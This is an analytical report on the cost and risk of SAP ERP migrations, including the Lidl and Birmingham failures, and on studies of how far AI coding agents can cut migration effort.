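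The extra work of going to a rival, which is what protects SAP, varies from part to part:

| Part | Converting ECC to S/4HANA | Moving to a rival's platform |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Convert to the new tables, merge some records | Map every field to a different structure |
| Custom code | Repair ABAP that relied on the old tables | Rewrite or drop all of it |
| Interfaces | Repair some, retest all | Rebuild the ERP end of each one |
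| Configuration | Carry most of it over | Start again |
| Permissions and audit controls | Adjust the existing roles | Design new roles |
| Testing | The whole chain | The whole chain |
| Cutover | One risky weekend | One risky weekend |
| Training | Changed screens | An unfamiliar product |

The gap is widest for custom code and configuration. It is narrow for testing and cutover, which any large change of platform requires.

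### What migrations cost

Migrating an ERP system costs most large companies between $100 million and $1 billion, according to McKinsey's *The end of ERP as we know it?*. The top of that range is twice the a16z essay's figure for the largest SAP migrations. McKinsey takes the numbers from its own benchmarks and sells advice on such programmes, so they are more useful for judging the order of magnitude than for setting a budget. The cost depends partly on how much a company tries to change. Companies that redesign their processes during the migration often need four to five years to recover the expense, McKinsey finds. Moving the existing setup with few changes costs less at first but brings fewer benefits.

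McKinsey also reports that one-off implementation usually costs several times as much as the software subscription. That pattern is old. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Beyond Computation*, described computers and software as only a small part of the much larger investment that a company makes around them. Computerworld later reported the average breakdown that Erik Brynjolfsson presented for a software project of $20.5 million:

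| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $0.8 million | 4% |
| Software | $3.2 million | 15% |
| Implementation (pilots, redesign of processes, consulting) | $9.3 million | 45% |
| Deployment (labour, travel, training) | $7.5 million | 36% |

(The items add up to $20.8 million, slightly more than the stated total, and the shares are based on the higher figure.) About four-fifths of the money paid for labour. Raduchel, a speaker at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), gave a higher estimate, with 90 to 95 percent of the cost of a major re-engineering project lying outside hardware and software. Neither source separates programming from other labour, so these figures can't show how much a coding agent could save.

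Some of the cost never appears in a project budget. Brynjolfsson and Hitt discuss a study of Fortune 1000 companies from 1987 to 1994, which found that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with $5 to $20 of stock market value. They think the extra $4 to $19 mostly reflects investment that accountants do not record, such as new processes and better-trained staff. Well-run companies may simply buy more computers, which makes the upper end of that range doubtful. But they also found that the measured benefits of computers were two to eight times as large over longer periods as over a single year, which is consistent with companies needing years to reorganise around a new system.

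### The claim that 70 percent of programmes fail

The a16z essay also says, without giving a source, that roughly 70 percent of large transformation programmes fail to meet their goals. The number goes back at least to 1993, when Michael Hammer and James Champy published *Reengineering the Corporation*. An article by the law firm Shearman & Sterling quotes their "unscientific estimate" that 50 to 70 percent of companies attempting re-engineering did not get the dramatic results they wanted. Re-engineering meant redesigning a company's processes from scratch, with or without new software.

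In 2000, Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that about 70% of "all change initiatives" fail, and called this a "brutal fact". They cited no data. Hughes (2011), in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, examined five published versions of the claim and found no valid and reliable evidence for any of them. StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?* attributes three of the five to Bain, McKinsey and the management writer John Kotter.

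Hughes (2022) reports in *Reflections* that the guest editors of a 2021 issue of the journal *Human Relations* cited the 2011 paper as support for the claim it had refuted, that most change initiatives fail. Hughes asked for a correction, and the journal refused.

So the 70 percent figure didn't come from measuring ERP projects or anything else. Still, McKinsey says 65 to 80 percent of large technology programmes exceed their planned budget or timeline, and only 25 to 35 percent achieve the effect on earnings and cash flow that they aimed for. These figures cover many kinds of technology, and neither is a failure rate in the ordinary sense, because a system that starts a month late and then works for twenty years counts as an overrun, and an ERP system that runs perfectly but never produces the promised savings counts as a miss. A company deciding whether to leave SAP would learn more from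 knowing how often a project ends in disaster, but no one seems to have a good estimate of that.

### Lidl's abandoned SAP project

Lidl, the German discount supermarket chain, wanted to replace its own stock system, Wawi, with one based on SAP. Home of Direct Commerce's *Lidl introduces new, centralized enterprise resource planning system* describes the aim as common processes for some 10,000 stores in 26 countries. Lidl developed a worldwide template with the integrator KPS and tried it in 100 Austrian stores. In 2016 the project, called eLWIS, appeared to be going well. Bdaily (2016) reported that Lidl could see its stock in near real time and that KPS expected the roll-out to speed up as each country reused the template. SAP gave Lidl an award the following year, according to RetailDetail.

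Lidl stopped the project in July 2018. It told employees in a letter that the goals were "not achievable with justifiable effort", according to *Lidl cancels SAP ERP implementation after spending 500M Euro and seven years*, a translation of German press reports by the software vendor MRPeasy. By then the system was running only in Austria, Northern Ireland and the United States. Outside experts estimate that Lidl spent €500 million in total, including consultants and SAP licences. Lidl's original budget is not public, so the size of any overrun is unknown.

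Press accounts trace the trouble to stock valuation, which Lidl based on purchase prices and SAP's standard retail software based on selling prices. If a store holds 100 cartons that cost €1 each and sell for €1.50, its stock is worth €100 by Lidl's method and €150 by SAP's. Cutting the selling price to €1.20 leaves the first figure unchanged and reduces the second to €120, so any program that calculates margins or losses must be written for the method in use. *Lidl cancels SAP introduction having sunk €500 million into it* reports that Lidl feared losing a competitive advantage if it changed its method, and had the software adapted instead. At one point several hundred consultants were working on the project, and costs rose while the system became less efficient.

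That explanation is plausible, but it comes from journalists and insiders. Lidl's public reason was economic. *Lidl ceases major project Elwis* (Schmnidtgen, 2018) quotes the conclusion that the cost-benefit analysis favoured developing Wawi further. Lidl could still make that choice because it had introduced the new system one country at a time and kept Wawi running elsewhere. Integration complexity was a moat here for the system Lidl had built for itself, and it kept SAP's product out.

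### Birmingham's move from SAP to Oracle

Birmingham City Council had run on SAP since 1999 and customised it heavily. When SAP announced the end of support, the council had to either move to SAP's S/4HANA or switch vendors, and in 2019 it chose Oracle Fusion, a cloud package for finance, payroll and personnel. Computer Weekly's *Birmingham City Council's Oracle implementation explained* (2024) puts the expected benefit at £10.9 million over nine years.

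The original budget was £19.965 million, including a contingency of only £1 million, according to The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon*. The council planned to start using the system by February 2021 but did not do so until April 2022. It soon could not produce auditable accounts. Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) reports that a custom tool for matching the council's books with its bank statements did not work, that the system misallocated about £2 billion of transactions, and that the council ran without fraud audit trails for more than 18 months. Temporary staff and consultants had to clear tens of thousands of errors, and the council struggled to collect local taxes, according to the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab. Schools Week's *Birmingham withdraws schools from £100m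 IT system* reports that headteachers waited months to learn their budgets and that some faced threats from bailiffs over unpaid bills.

The council eventually decided to reinstall Oracle from scratch. The rebuilt system went live in August 2026, and the programme's director reported no "showstopper" faults. By November the two attempts had cost £128.1 million, 6.4 times the original budget, even though the council had left schools out of the second one. The £108 million overrun is about ten times the saving the council had expected over nine years. The Audit Reform Lab's estimate of £216.5 million by April 2026 also counts lost savings and weaker tax collection.

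Many accounts link the project to the council's effective bankruptcy in 2023. Computer Weekly's *Auditor* reports that Grant Thornton, the council's external auditor, called the project a contributory but not fundamental factor in the council's financial position.

### Technical faults and the decisions behind them

In both projects the software had real faults. People's decisions had caused most of them, or had let them reach a live system.

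| Technical fault | Decision or failing behind it |
|---|---|
| Lidl's adapted system did not suit countries with high turnover | Lidl kept its own way of valuing stock |
| Birmingham's bank reconciliation tool did not work | The council changed Oracle's software to fit its old processes, against its own rule |
| Birmingham went live with untested parts of its core accounting | Officers did not understand the risk, and the suppliers approved the launch |
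| Birmingham loaded poor data into the new system | The council relied on its suppliers' methods and lacked the skills to check them |

The evidence for Birmingham is much stronger because Grant Thornton investigated and published a 66-page report in February 2025. Grant Thornton found that users were "unprepared and unequipped" for the system. Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council* quotes the report's description of a culture in which "bad news was not welcome". Progress reports included the serious problems in the detail but not in the main messages. Councillors felt unable to question the project properly and relied on senior officers and suppliers. High staff turnover also weakened the project's management.

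Computer Weekly's *Why did IT suppliers allow Birmingham City Council to go live with Oracle?* (2025) reports two auditors' accounts of the testing, which differ slightly in emphasis. Mark Stocks of Grant Thornton told councillors that four core parts of the system had not been tested, including the main ledger and bank reconciliation. His colleague Thomas Foster said the council had finished testing in many areas and had concentrated on payroll, so other important parts got less attention. Stocks also said, "The information was there to stop this". All the suppliers had advised the council to go live, but with caveats that officers should have examined.

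It is still unclear how much blame the suppliers deserve. Grant Thornton assessed them in a separate report that the council has kept confidential because of possible legal action, so the public evidence is bound to make the council look more responsible. On that evidence, the organisational causes were more serious in Birmingham. A working reconciliation tool would have removed one large fault, but the council would still have launched with untrained staff and bad data. Which causes mattered more at Lidl is harder to judge, since a different data design in SAP's product might have avoided the conflict.

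Neither case is typical. A spokesperson quoted by Computer Weekly noted that other councils install finance systems every year without a failure on Birmingham's scale. But even a small chance of such a failure adds to the expected cost of moving. Suppose a council plans to spend £20 million and sees a one-in-ten chance of spending another £108 million. Its expected cost is then about £31 million. If agents halved the planned spending but left the risk unchanged, the expected cost would fall by only a third, to about £21 million. Upgrading with the existing vendor carries some of the same risk, so only the difference between the two risks favours the incumbent.

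## Migration work that AI agents can do

Premise 2 is that AI agents can do much of the labour in a migration. Researchers have tested this mainly on custom code, one of the eight parts of the pump manufacturer's project. SAP also started with custom code, and released its first agent for the job in June 2026.

### How an agent handles custom code

Suppose the manufacturer is converting ECC to S/4HANA and has 5,000 custom programs. It first has to find out which ones are used. SAP (2022) told customers to record which programs run in the live system and upload the record to a migration app, which proposes the programs to migrate. The customer corrects the proposal by hand, and the conversion software deletes the rest. None of this needs AI, but the record has to cover a long enough period. A program that calculates dealers' bonuses every December would look unused in data from January to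 November.

An agent can then trace dependencies, meaning the tables each program reads or changes and the other programs it calls. An agent that reads only the code will miss links that are stored elsewhere. For example, an ABAP program can use a table to look up which program to run next.

Next, the agent marks each program as one to keep, replace or retire. It can explain what the code does and look for a standard S/4HANA function that does the same thing. But it has to ask the finance department whether the company still needs a program such as the one that holds back a tenth of the pumps' price.

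For the programs that stay, the ABAP Test Cockpit, a checking tool, lists the lines that may not work in S/4HANA. SAP already offered "quick fixes", which use fixed rules to repair many of these lines at once. *Will Usage-Based Pricing Broaden Agentic ABAP Development?* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that SAP's new agent works through the same list and repairs each line with either a fixed rule or a change written by a language model. An agent therefore competes with a programmer who already has these tools, and its main advantage is on the lines that no rule covers.

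The agent then compiles the program, reads any error messages and tries again. Customers can also use other companies' agents for this, because SAP released an MCP server for ABAP in the second quarter of 2026.

Once the program compiles, the agent runs the same orders through the old and new versions and compares the invoices, ledger entries and stock records. It fixes the program when a difference comes from a mistake and lists the differences it can't explain. A programmer reviews the changed lines and the comparison, and someone from the business approves any change in how the company works.

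### Matching data fields

An agent can match data fields in much the same way. It reads the table definitions and sample records from both systems, proposes which old field corresponds to which new one, and writes a conversion program. It then loads a test copy and compares the totals.

Suppose the old field for payment terms contains the values 30, 60 and 99. The agent can reasonably guess that 30 and 60 are days. It may notice that 99 appears only in utilities' records, but someone in finance has to explain that it means "pay after installation".

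Comparing totals won't catch every mistake. If the conversion program moved a debt of €10,000 from one of the utility's depots to another, the sum of all debts would still be correct, but the wrong depot would receive the payment reminder.

### Behavioural equivalence

A new program is behaviourally equivalent to the old one if, for every possible input and every possible state of the stored data, it produces the same output and leaves the same data behind. Compiling the new program doesn't show that the two match in any case, and a successful test shows only that they match for one input and one state of the data.

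Suppose the utility's 40 pumps cost €1,000 each. The hold-back program should bill €36,000 now and €4,000 after the utility has tested them. It reads a line of text in which the first 18 characters are the product number and the next two are the percentage to hold back, here 10. Panaya's *Automatic Code Corrections* lists S/4HANA's longer, 40-character product numbers among the common reasons for repairing custom code.

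The agent makes room for the longer number, which moves the percentage to positions 41 and 42. But it misses an instruction elsewhere that still reads the percentage from positions 19 and 20. Those positions are now blank, and ABAP converts a blank to zero, so the program withholds nothing and bills the utility the full €40,000.

The program compiles because reading two characters from a line of text is legal. It may also pass its tests. If they check only that the program posts an invoice and that debits equal credits, invoices for €40,000 and €36,000 both pass. To catch the fault, a test must include a customer with a hold-back and check the invoice amount against the correct one.

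*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trap. In its example, a toy shop's program checks the first bit of a toy's 32-bit number to tell whether the toy is recent. When the number grows to 64 bits, a "31" in the program has to become "63", but the program still compiles if the "31" is left unchanged.

More tests help, and agents can run many of them. If a fault affects one invoice in a thousand, a test of 500 randomly chosen invoices has a 61 percent chance of missing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). With 5,000 invoices, the chance falls below 1 percent. The manufacturer could replay a year of orders through both systems, but this can't test a rule that none of those orders triggered.

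### Writing ABAP with help from error messages

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 180 programming tasks in August and September 2025. Of these tasks, 164 were adapted from HumanEval, a well-known set of short Python exercises, and the other 16 involved database tables of the kind that SAP programs use. Each model attempted every task ten times. When an attempt failed, the model received the error message from a standard SAP trial system and could correct its code up to five times.

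OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 19 percent of the tasks on the first attempt and 77 percent after five rounds of feedback. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 started higher, at 24 percent, and finished slightly lower than GPT-5. A weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, went from 0 to 21 percent.

About 85 percent of GPT-5's errors occurred at the syntax check, before any test of the program's logic. Models often make syntax errors in ABAP because there is little public code for them to learn from, but a compiler can easily detect these. The low first-attempt scores are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent with access to an SAP system would perform.

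Feedback helped less with tasks that a model had misunderstood. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 usually solved a task in nearly all of their ten attempts or in almost none. Wallraven and colleagues concluded that the models were not reliable enough to write ABAP without supervision.

The benchmark is better evidence that models can learn to write ABAP than that they can migrate it. Every task was to write a short new program, while the manufacturer's agent has to change old programs without breaking them. GPT-5 reached about 68 percent on the 16 tasks with database tables, but that is too few tasks to show much. The HumanEval exercises have also been public since 2021, so the models' training data probably included Python solutions to them.

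### Rules that go missing

The closest public experiment to a real ERP migration involves a Brazilian company's software for managing shopping malls, which has more than 200 customers. The software is written in Visual Basic 6, a language Microsoft stopped supporting in 2008. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to rewrite 12 of the software's features in C#, a modern language.

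Alves, who maintains the old system, first went through the code by hand and listed 160 business rules and 171 database operations. The agent received the old code, written instructions and a template for the new project. It had one session for each feature and no human feedback. Alves then checked whether each rule worked as before and whether the new version stored the same data.

| Complexity | Features | Rules preserved | Database operations preserved | Overall | Average cost |
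|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 83% | 100% | 92% | $1.66 |
| Medium | 4 | 85% | 77% | 81% | $4.97 |
| High | 2 | 42% | 51% | 47% | $10.23 |

Overall, the agent preserved 70 percent of the rules and operations. It left out 94 of the other 100 and got six wrong. It had access to the code it left out.

In the old purchasing module, for example, saving a request emailed the managers who had to approve it and held it until they answered. The new version saved the request without contacting them. In another feature, the agent left out a check for an existing record, so the new program added a duplicate each time instead of updating the record. Both programs would look fine in a quick demonstration.

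The agent often missed rules in code attached to the screens or in settings the program loads at startup. It did better when the rules were together in the main program files, even when the feature was more complicated. Agents may therefore miss rules in old ERP systems, where programmers have added exceptions in many different places.

The 47 percent is probably well below what a company could achieve. Alves and colleagues deliberately gave the agent only one session, and expected it to do better over repeated rounds with feedback. The figure comes from only two features of one system. The scoring seems sound, since a second engineer independently checked all 160 rules and agreed with Alves on 149.

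The 12 sessions took about an hour in total and cost $50.29. The agent's work is almost free, and the expense is in finding what it left out. Alves could find the omissions because he knew the system and had already listed its rules. A company whose programmers retired years ago has no such list, so it wouldn't know which 30 percent was missing.

### Tests that the agent did not write

An agent that misses a rule when it rewrites a program may miss it again when it writes the tests, and the faulty program will then pass. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to avoid this. The system translates all the files of a software project from one programming language to another.

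Nobody can check in general whether two programs behave the same way, so CodeMeepo uses three conditions instead. The new program must build, pass a fixed set of tests from outside the system, and have a working counterpart for every part of the old program.

CodeMeepo divides the job among several agents. Some analyse the old project and split the work into milestones. One agent then writes the code for a milestone, and another runs the tests for that milestone and all the earlier ones. The coding agent receives a report of what failed but never sees the tests. After the last milestone, a separate agent compares the old and new projects part by part, and anything missing becomes a new milestone. A program with fixed rules, not an agent, decides when the work is finished.

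Habibi and colleagues compared CodeMeepo with ReCodeAgent, an earlier system with several agents, on nine projects. Both used the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.

| Projects | Tests | Passed by CodeMeepo | Passed by ReCodeAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four libraries, Java to Python | 1,180 | 1,166 | 1,029 |
| Four small projects, C to Rust | 63 | 63 | 47 |
| A network switch program, Python to Rust | 105 | 105 | 53 |
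| Total | 1,348 | 1,334 | 1,129 |

The switch program is the most relevant to ERP, because it runs in real networks and depends on databases and other software around it. A single agent passed only 27 of the program's 105 tests. CodeMeepo used the same model but organised the work better, and passed nearly four times as many. The comparison of old and new code also found four behaviours that no test covered, and CodeMeepo added them. Similar omissions caused most of the failures in the shopping mall software.

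These results depend on having good tests. Habibi and colleagues wrote the 105 tests for the switch program and built a simulated switch to run them on. The manufacturer has no such tests for its hold-back program and would have to write them, most likely from old orders and their invoices. The switch program is also small, at about 15,600 lines, while the core of the shopping mall software alone has 819,000.

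An agent also needs somewhere to run the tests. *Environment-in-the-Loop* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating the code migration without the environment the code runs in leaves the work "only half complete", because some errors appear only when the program runs. It cites an agent that set up 33 of 50 software projects so that their tests would run. An ERP system is harder to set up because it needs realistic data and stand-ins for the bank, warehouse and tax office systems. It must also be isolated from live systems, or a test might place a real order with a supplier.

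### Time saved at Google

None of these experiments measured how many hours of human work the agents saved, but an older study at Google includes an estimate. Over twelve months, three developers used a language model to help with 39 migrations, each changing one kind of ID from 32 to 64 bits. A growing service can run out of 32-bit IDs because they can't go above 2,147,483,647. An earlier migration of this kind took about two years by hand.

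Every night, the system searched Google's code for places that used the number, starting with direct uses and then following links up to five steps away. It sorted the places by how likely they were to need a change and sent the likely ones to the model. It discarded any change that did nothing useful, failed to compile or broke an existing test. The developers reviewed the remaining changes and sent them to the teams that owned the code.

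The three developers submitted 595 changes. The model wrote 36 percent of them alone and started another 38 percent, which a developer then edited. Developers wrote the remaining 26 percent. The developers estimated that the system halved the total time, but Ziftci and colleagues did not track hours, and the developers had helped improve the system they were judging.

Even if the estimate is right, the saving in time was smaller than the model's share of the changes. People still had to check the model's work, which involved 306 reviewers in 149 teams. For the two largest migrations, the teams also released the changes slowly in case something broke, which the system did not speed up. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that review and release remained largely human work.

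Google used an internal version of Gemini that is now well out of date. Some files were too long for it, and it was weak in one of the languages involved. A current model would write more of the changes. But Google had advantages that few SAP customers have. It keeps its code in one searchable place, most of that code has automatic tests, and all 39 migrations made the same kind of change.

### SAP's own agents

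SAP now offers seven AI assistants for migration, covering system analysis, data, custom code, configuration, testing, roll-out and project management. The first release is for customers moving from ECC to the private cloud edition of S/4HANA. SAP (2026) aims to cut the total effort of a migration by at least 35 percent, and eventually to have agents plan and carry out most of it. According to Kirkpatrick, the target for custom code alone is a 40 percent gain in efficiency.

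Those are ambitions, and SAP has yet to publish measured results to support them. They are far more modest than the claim by Tessera's founder that six people can do the work of sixty, which would be a 90 percent cut even if both teams needed the same time. A 35 percent cut would leave 39 of the sixty. Any saving may also be smaller across the whole programme.

SAP has a reason to exaggerate the savings, since it wants customers to move to S/4HANA soon. But it also relies on integrators to recommend its products and assures these firms that the assistants will not replace them, so it has a reason to be modest about what the assistants can do.

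Sonja Liénard, who heads SAP's ABAP platform, named two risks in an interview that SAP published in August 2026. AI can write plausible code with subtle errors, and a migration can lose business logic. The hold-back program illustrates the first risk, and the missing approval emails in the shopping mall software illustrate the second. SAP's answer is to have agents run the checks while developers make the decisions.

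SAP (2026) has also introduced its own model for understanding ABAP code, SAP-ABAP-1. Wallraven and colleagues did not include it in their benchmark, so it is unclear whether it outperforms general models. In November 2026, Software Heroes' *DSAG Future Day and WG Meeting* (2026) reported that SAP's ABAP work was focused on three agents: one to migrate custom code, one to bring it closer to SAP's standards, and one to modernise old applications.

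### What public tests leave out

The experiments used models of very different ages:

| Study | Model | Work tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziftci and colleagues | Internal Gemini model, published in 2025 | One repeated change in Google's code | Model wrote or started 74% of changes |
| Wallraven and colleagues | GPT-5, the best of eight, in 2025 | Short new ABAP programs | 77% of tasks solved |
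| Alves and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, in April 2026 | 12 features of an old ERP system | 70% of rules and operations preserved |
| Habibi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5, in 2026 | Nine repositories in new languages | 99% of tests passed |

None of these studies used Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models in December 2026. Both would probably make fewer syntax errors in ABAP and overlook fewer rules than the models tested, so the results in the table likely understate how well agents can now write code. Even a better model, however, can't tell from the code whether a contract clause has lapsed.

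No public experiment has tested agents on a customised SAP system with a company's real data. Wallraven and colleagues used a trial system without any company's custom code. Alves and colleagues had real ERP code, but they kept the old database to avoid migrating data. The 12 features also make up only about 7 percent of the two modules they came from. CodeMeepo's projects were not business software.

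A proper test would need a company's custom code, its settings, at least a year of its data, and accounts that its auditors have accepted. Few companies would publish those, because they contain salaries, prices and customers' details. Invented data would be safer to share, but it would lack oddities such as the payment term 99, which cause much of the difficulty. SAP, the integrators and the start-ups that sell such agents can test them privately on their customers' systems, but they have little reason to publish bad results.

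The manufacturer could run its own small test before it signs a contract. It could pick 50 custom programs, including some that nobody understands, and give half to an agent and half to programmers who have SAP's quick fixes. It could then replay last year's orders, including the December closing, through both sets. The figure to compare is the number of hours people spent on each half before finance approved the results, because the agent's bill would hardly matter.

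## How far faster coding shortens a whole programme

A trial on 50 custom programs would show the manufacturer how much AI agents reduce coding labour. But coding is only part of the migration the manufacturer has to pay for. Premise 3 is that the saving extends to the whole programme.

Forrester's *The “Death” Of IT Services Is Greatly Exaggerated* puts coding at roughly one-third of the effort in any delivery project. The rest goes on specifications, architecture, coordination between teams, integration, testing and project governance. The estimate is a useful starting point, though Forrester doesn't explain where it comes from. The share must vary a good deal, since a company that mostly uses standard functions needs less code than one with 5,000 custom programs.

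### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part's share of the running time allows. The same reasoning applies to labour. If a share *p* of the effort becomes *s* times faster, the remaining effort is

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

and the saving is *p* × (1 − 1/*s*).

Suppose the migration takes 300 person-months, of which coding takes 100. If agents make coding five times faster, it takes 20 person-months and the total falls to 220, a saving of 27 percent. Even if coding took no time, the other 200 person-months would remain, so faster coding cannot save more than a third.

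| Share of effort that agents speed up | Saving at 2 times faster | At 5 times | At 10 times | With no human time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third (coding alone) | 17% | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| 62.5% | 31% | 50% | 56% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 45% | 72% | 81% | 90% |

Once coding is five times faster, making it ten times faster saves only another 3 percent of the programme's total effort. Extending the fivefold speed-up from coding, which is a third of the work, to half of the work saves another 13 percent. To halve the total effort with a fivefold speed-up, agents would have to cover 62.5 percent of the work, nearly twice coding's share. For six people to do the work of sixty, as Tessera claims, agents would have to cover at least 90 percent of the work, even if that part took no human time. The claim therefore depends on agents covering design, data, testing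 and training as well as coding.

A fivefold speed-up is plausible for some tasks. Bühlmann (2026), in *KI-Agenten müssen ihren Nutzen noch beweisen*, reports that the time needed to build an AI agent fell from about 13 hours to two and a half in SAP's internal tests. But there are no independent figures for complex customer systems, and building something new is easier than changing old ABAP code without breaking it. Any estimate of the speed-up also has to include the hours people spend checking the agent's work. Google's developers estimated that their migrations took half the time, although the model had written or started about three-quarters of the changes. Doubling the speed of coding alone would shorten the whole programme by 17 percent.

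The formula also assumes that the other work stays the same. If faster coding produced more changes to test and coordinate, and this raised the other work from 200 to 220 person-months, the total would be 240 person-months and the saving would fall from 27 to 20 percent.

### Effort and elapsed time

Effort is the number of hours people work, while elapsed time is how long the company waits. Elapsed time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before.

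The manufacturer's programme might begin with four months of design. Programmers then spend six months writing custom code, while other staff spend eight months cleaning data and agreeing on what counts as a customer. Testing needs both the code and the data, and takes five months. Rehearsals and cutover take another month. The programme lasts 4 + 8 + 5 + 1 = 18 months.

If agents cut the coding from six months to five weeks, the programme still lasts 18 months, because the data isn't ready. If they halve the data work instead, coding becomes the longer branch and the programme lasts 16 months. Agents have to shorten both branches to bring it down to 14. Even then, if the finance department allows a cutover only at the end of a quarter, a team that finishes five weeks early may have to wait.

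Standard Bank in South Africa ran into this kind of delay during its ERP migration, when it had to convert its stored text to Unicode, a standard that gives every character in every alphabet its own number. The bank's Vanessa Padiachee said the conversion was harder than expected, became "a critical dependency" and should have started much earlier (Tredger, 2026, *Agentic AI takes centre stage in SAP's autonomous enterprise push*). Faster coding elsewhere in the programme would have done little to bring the launch forward.

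People often confuse effort with elapsed time. Techzine's *SAP launches the autonomous enterprise at Sapphire 2026* (2026) reported that SAP's migration tools would cut migration time by 35 percent, but SAP had claimed a reduction in effort. In the 18-month example, agents could cut total effort by more than a quarter without bringing the launch date forward.

### What the forecasts measure

McKinsey expects agents to cut the effort of implementing an ERP system by at least half and the duration by half. Design and build would take two to three months instead of six to nine, testing would take about 80 percent less effort, and preparing training would take 90 percent less. These forecasts are based on early proofs of concept. McKinsey also observes that integrators mostly still use their established methods, with AI added in places, because clients are wary of experiments in large ERP programmes.

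SAP's claims are harder to interpret. In May 2026 it announced a reduction of more than 35 percent in migration effort. According to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times report, SAP also says that customers could spend up to 50 percent less on outside consultants once SAP has changed its software. SAPinsider and Bain's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026) both apply the 50 percent figure to effort, so either SAP has made several claims or the measures have been mixed up.

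SAP's figures of 35 and 50 percent can both be right if the first applies to all the work and the second only to the consultants' share. For example, if consultants do 70 percent of the work and the client's staff do the rest, halving the consultants' work cuts the total by 35 percent. SAP has not explained its figures this way, but a client should still ask whose hours a forecast includes.

Aiman Ezzat, Capgemini's chief executive, laughed when the Financial Times asked him about SAP's 50 percent figure. "We don't see 50 per cent," he said. He added that Capgemini had redesigned how it installs SAP to make the work cheaper and faster, but he didn't give a figure of his own.

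The figures closest to current practice come from HFS Research's *CIOs must stop conflating AI in SAP operations*, which draws on an assessment of 25 S/4HANA service providers. The firms report improvements of 20 to 30 percent in developer productivity, 20 percent in build effort and 30 percent in the testing cycle. HFS considers the gains real, but the firms supplied the numbers themselves.

| Source | What falls | By how much | Basis | Commercial interest |
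|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Effort and duration of the programme | At least half, and half | First proofs of concept | Sells advice on ERP programmes |
| SAP | Total migration effort | More than 35% | Its own estimate | Wants customers to move to S/4HANA |
| SAP | Cost of outside consultants | Up to 50% | Planned changes to its products | Wants customers to move to S/4HANA |
| Capgemini | Cost of installing SAP | Less than 50% | Its own projects | Sells the labour that would be saved |
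| 25 firms assessed by HFS Research | Build effort and testing cycle | 20% and 30% | The firms' own reports | Compete for migration contracts |

The comparison below applies McKinsey's forecast and the firms' reports to the same programme of 300 person-months. The split of those person-months is invented. The comparison also assumes that effort falls by the same percentage as duration, both for design and build in McKinsey's forecast and for testing in the firms' reports.

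| Work, in person-months | Without agents | With McKinsey's forecast | With the firms' reported gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and build | 150 | 50 | 120 |
| Testing | 60 | 12 | 42 |
| Preparing training | 15 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Everything else | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 300 | 138.5 | 252 |
| Saving | | 54% | 16% |

McKinsey's savings for each phase can produce its total only if most of the effort lies in the work that agents speed up. If "everything else" took half of the programme instead of a quarter, the same forecast would give a total saving of 36 percent, about SAP's figure. SAP and McKinsey could therefore agree on how good the agents are and still give different totals because they have different programmes in mind.

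A company signing a contract now has better grounds to expect a saving of about a sixth than a saving of half. SAP planned to release its migration assistants from the third quarter of 2026, so hardly any large company can have completed a migration with them. Bayer, the German drugmaker, is midway through a six-year SAP overhaul and uses 30 agents for coding and testing. Jochen Kamp, who leads the project, describes "significantly fewer consultants" as a goal, and the report gives no measured saving.

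### Two studies of programmers' output

Two studies from 2026 measured how AI changes programmers' output. Unlike the benchmarks, both tracked work beyond coding, though neither covers ERP migrations.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its technology chief set a public target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed with the help of AI within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before it joins the main program. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

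The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they adopted the tools with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase reached all developers at about the same time, so the data can't show whether AI caused it.

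Developers' output rose only about 12 percent when they first started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. Heavy users roughly tripled their output within nine months and light users gained nothing, though this may be partly because productive developers use AI more. Code changes also grew larger, which is evidence that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

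Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections created since 2022, but by only about 12 percent in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason for the difference. A customer's old ABAP code is more like the older collections.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. The manufacturer would take a greater risk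 by copying this solution, because an error in the hold-back program goes straight into invoices and the ledger.

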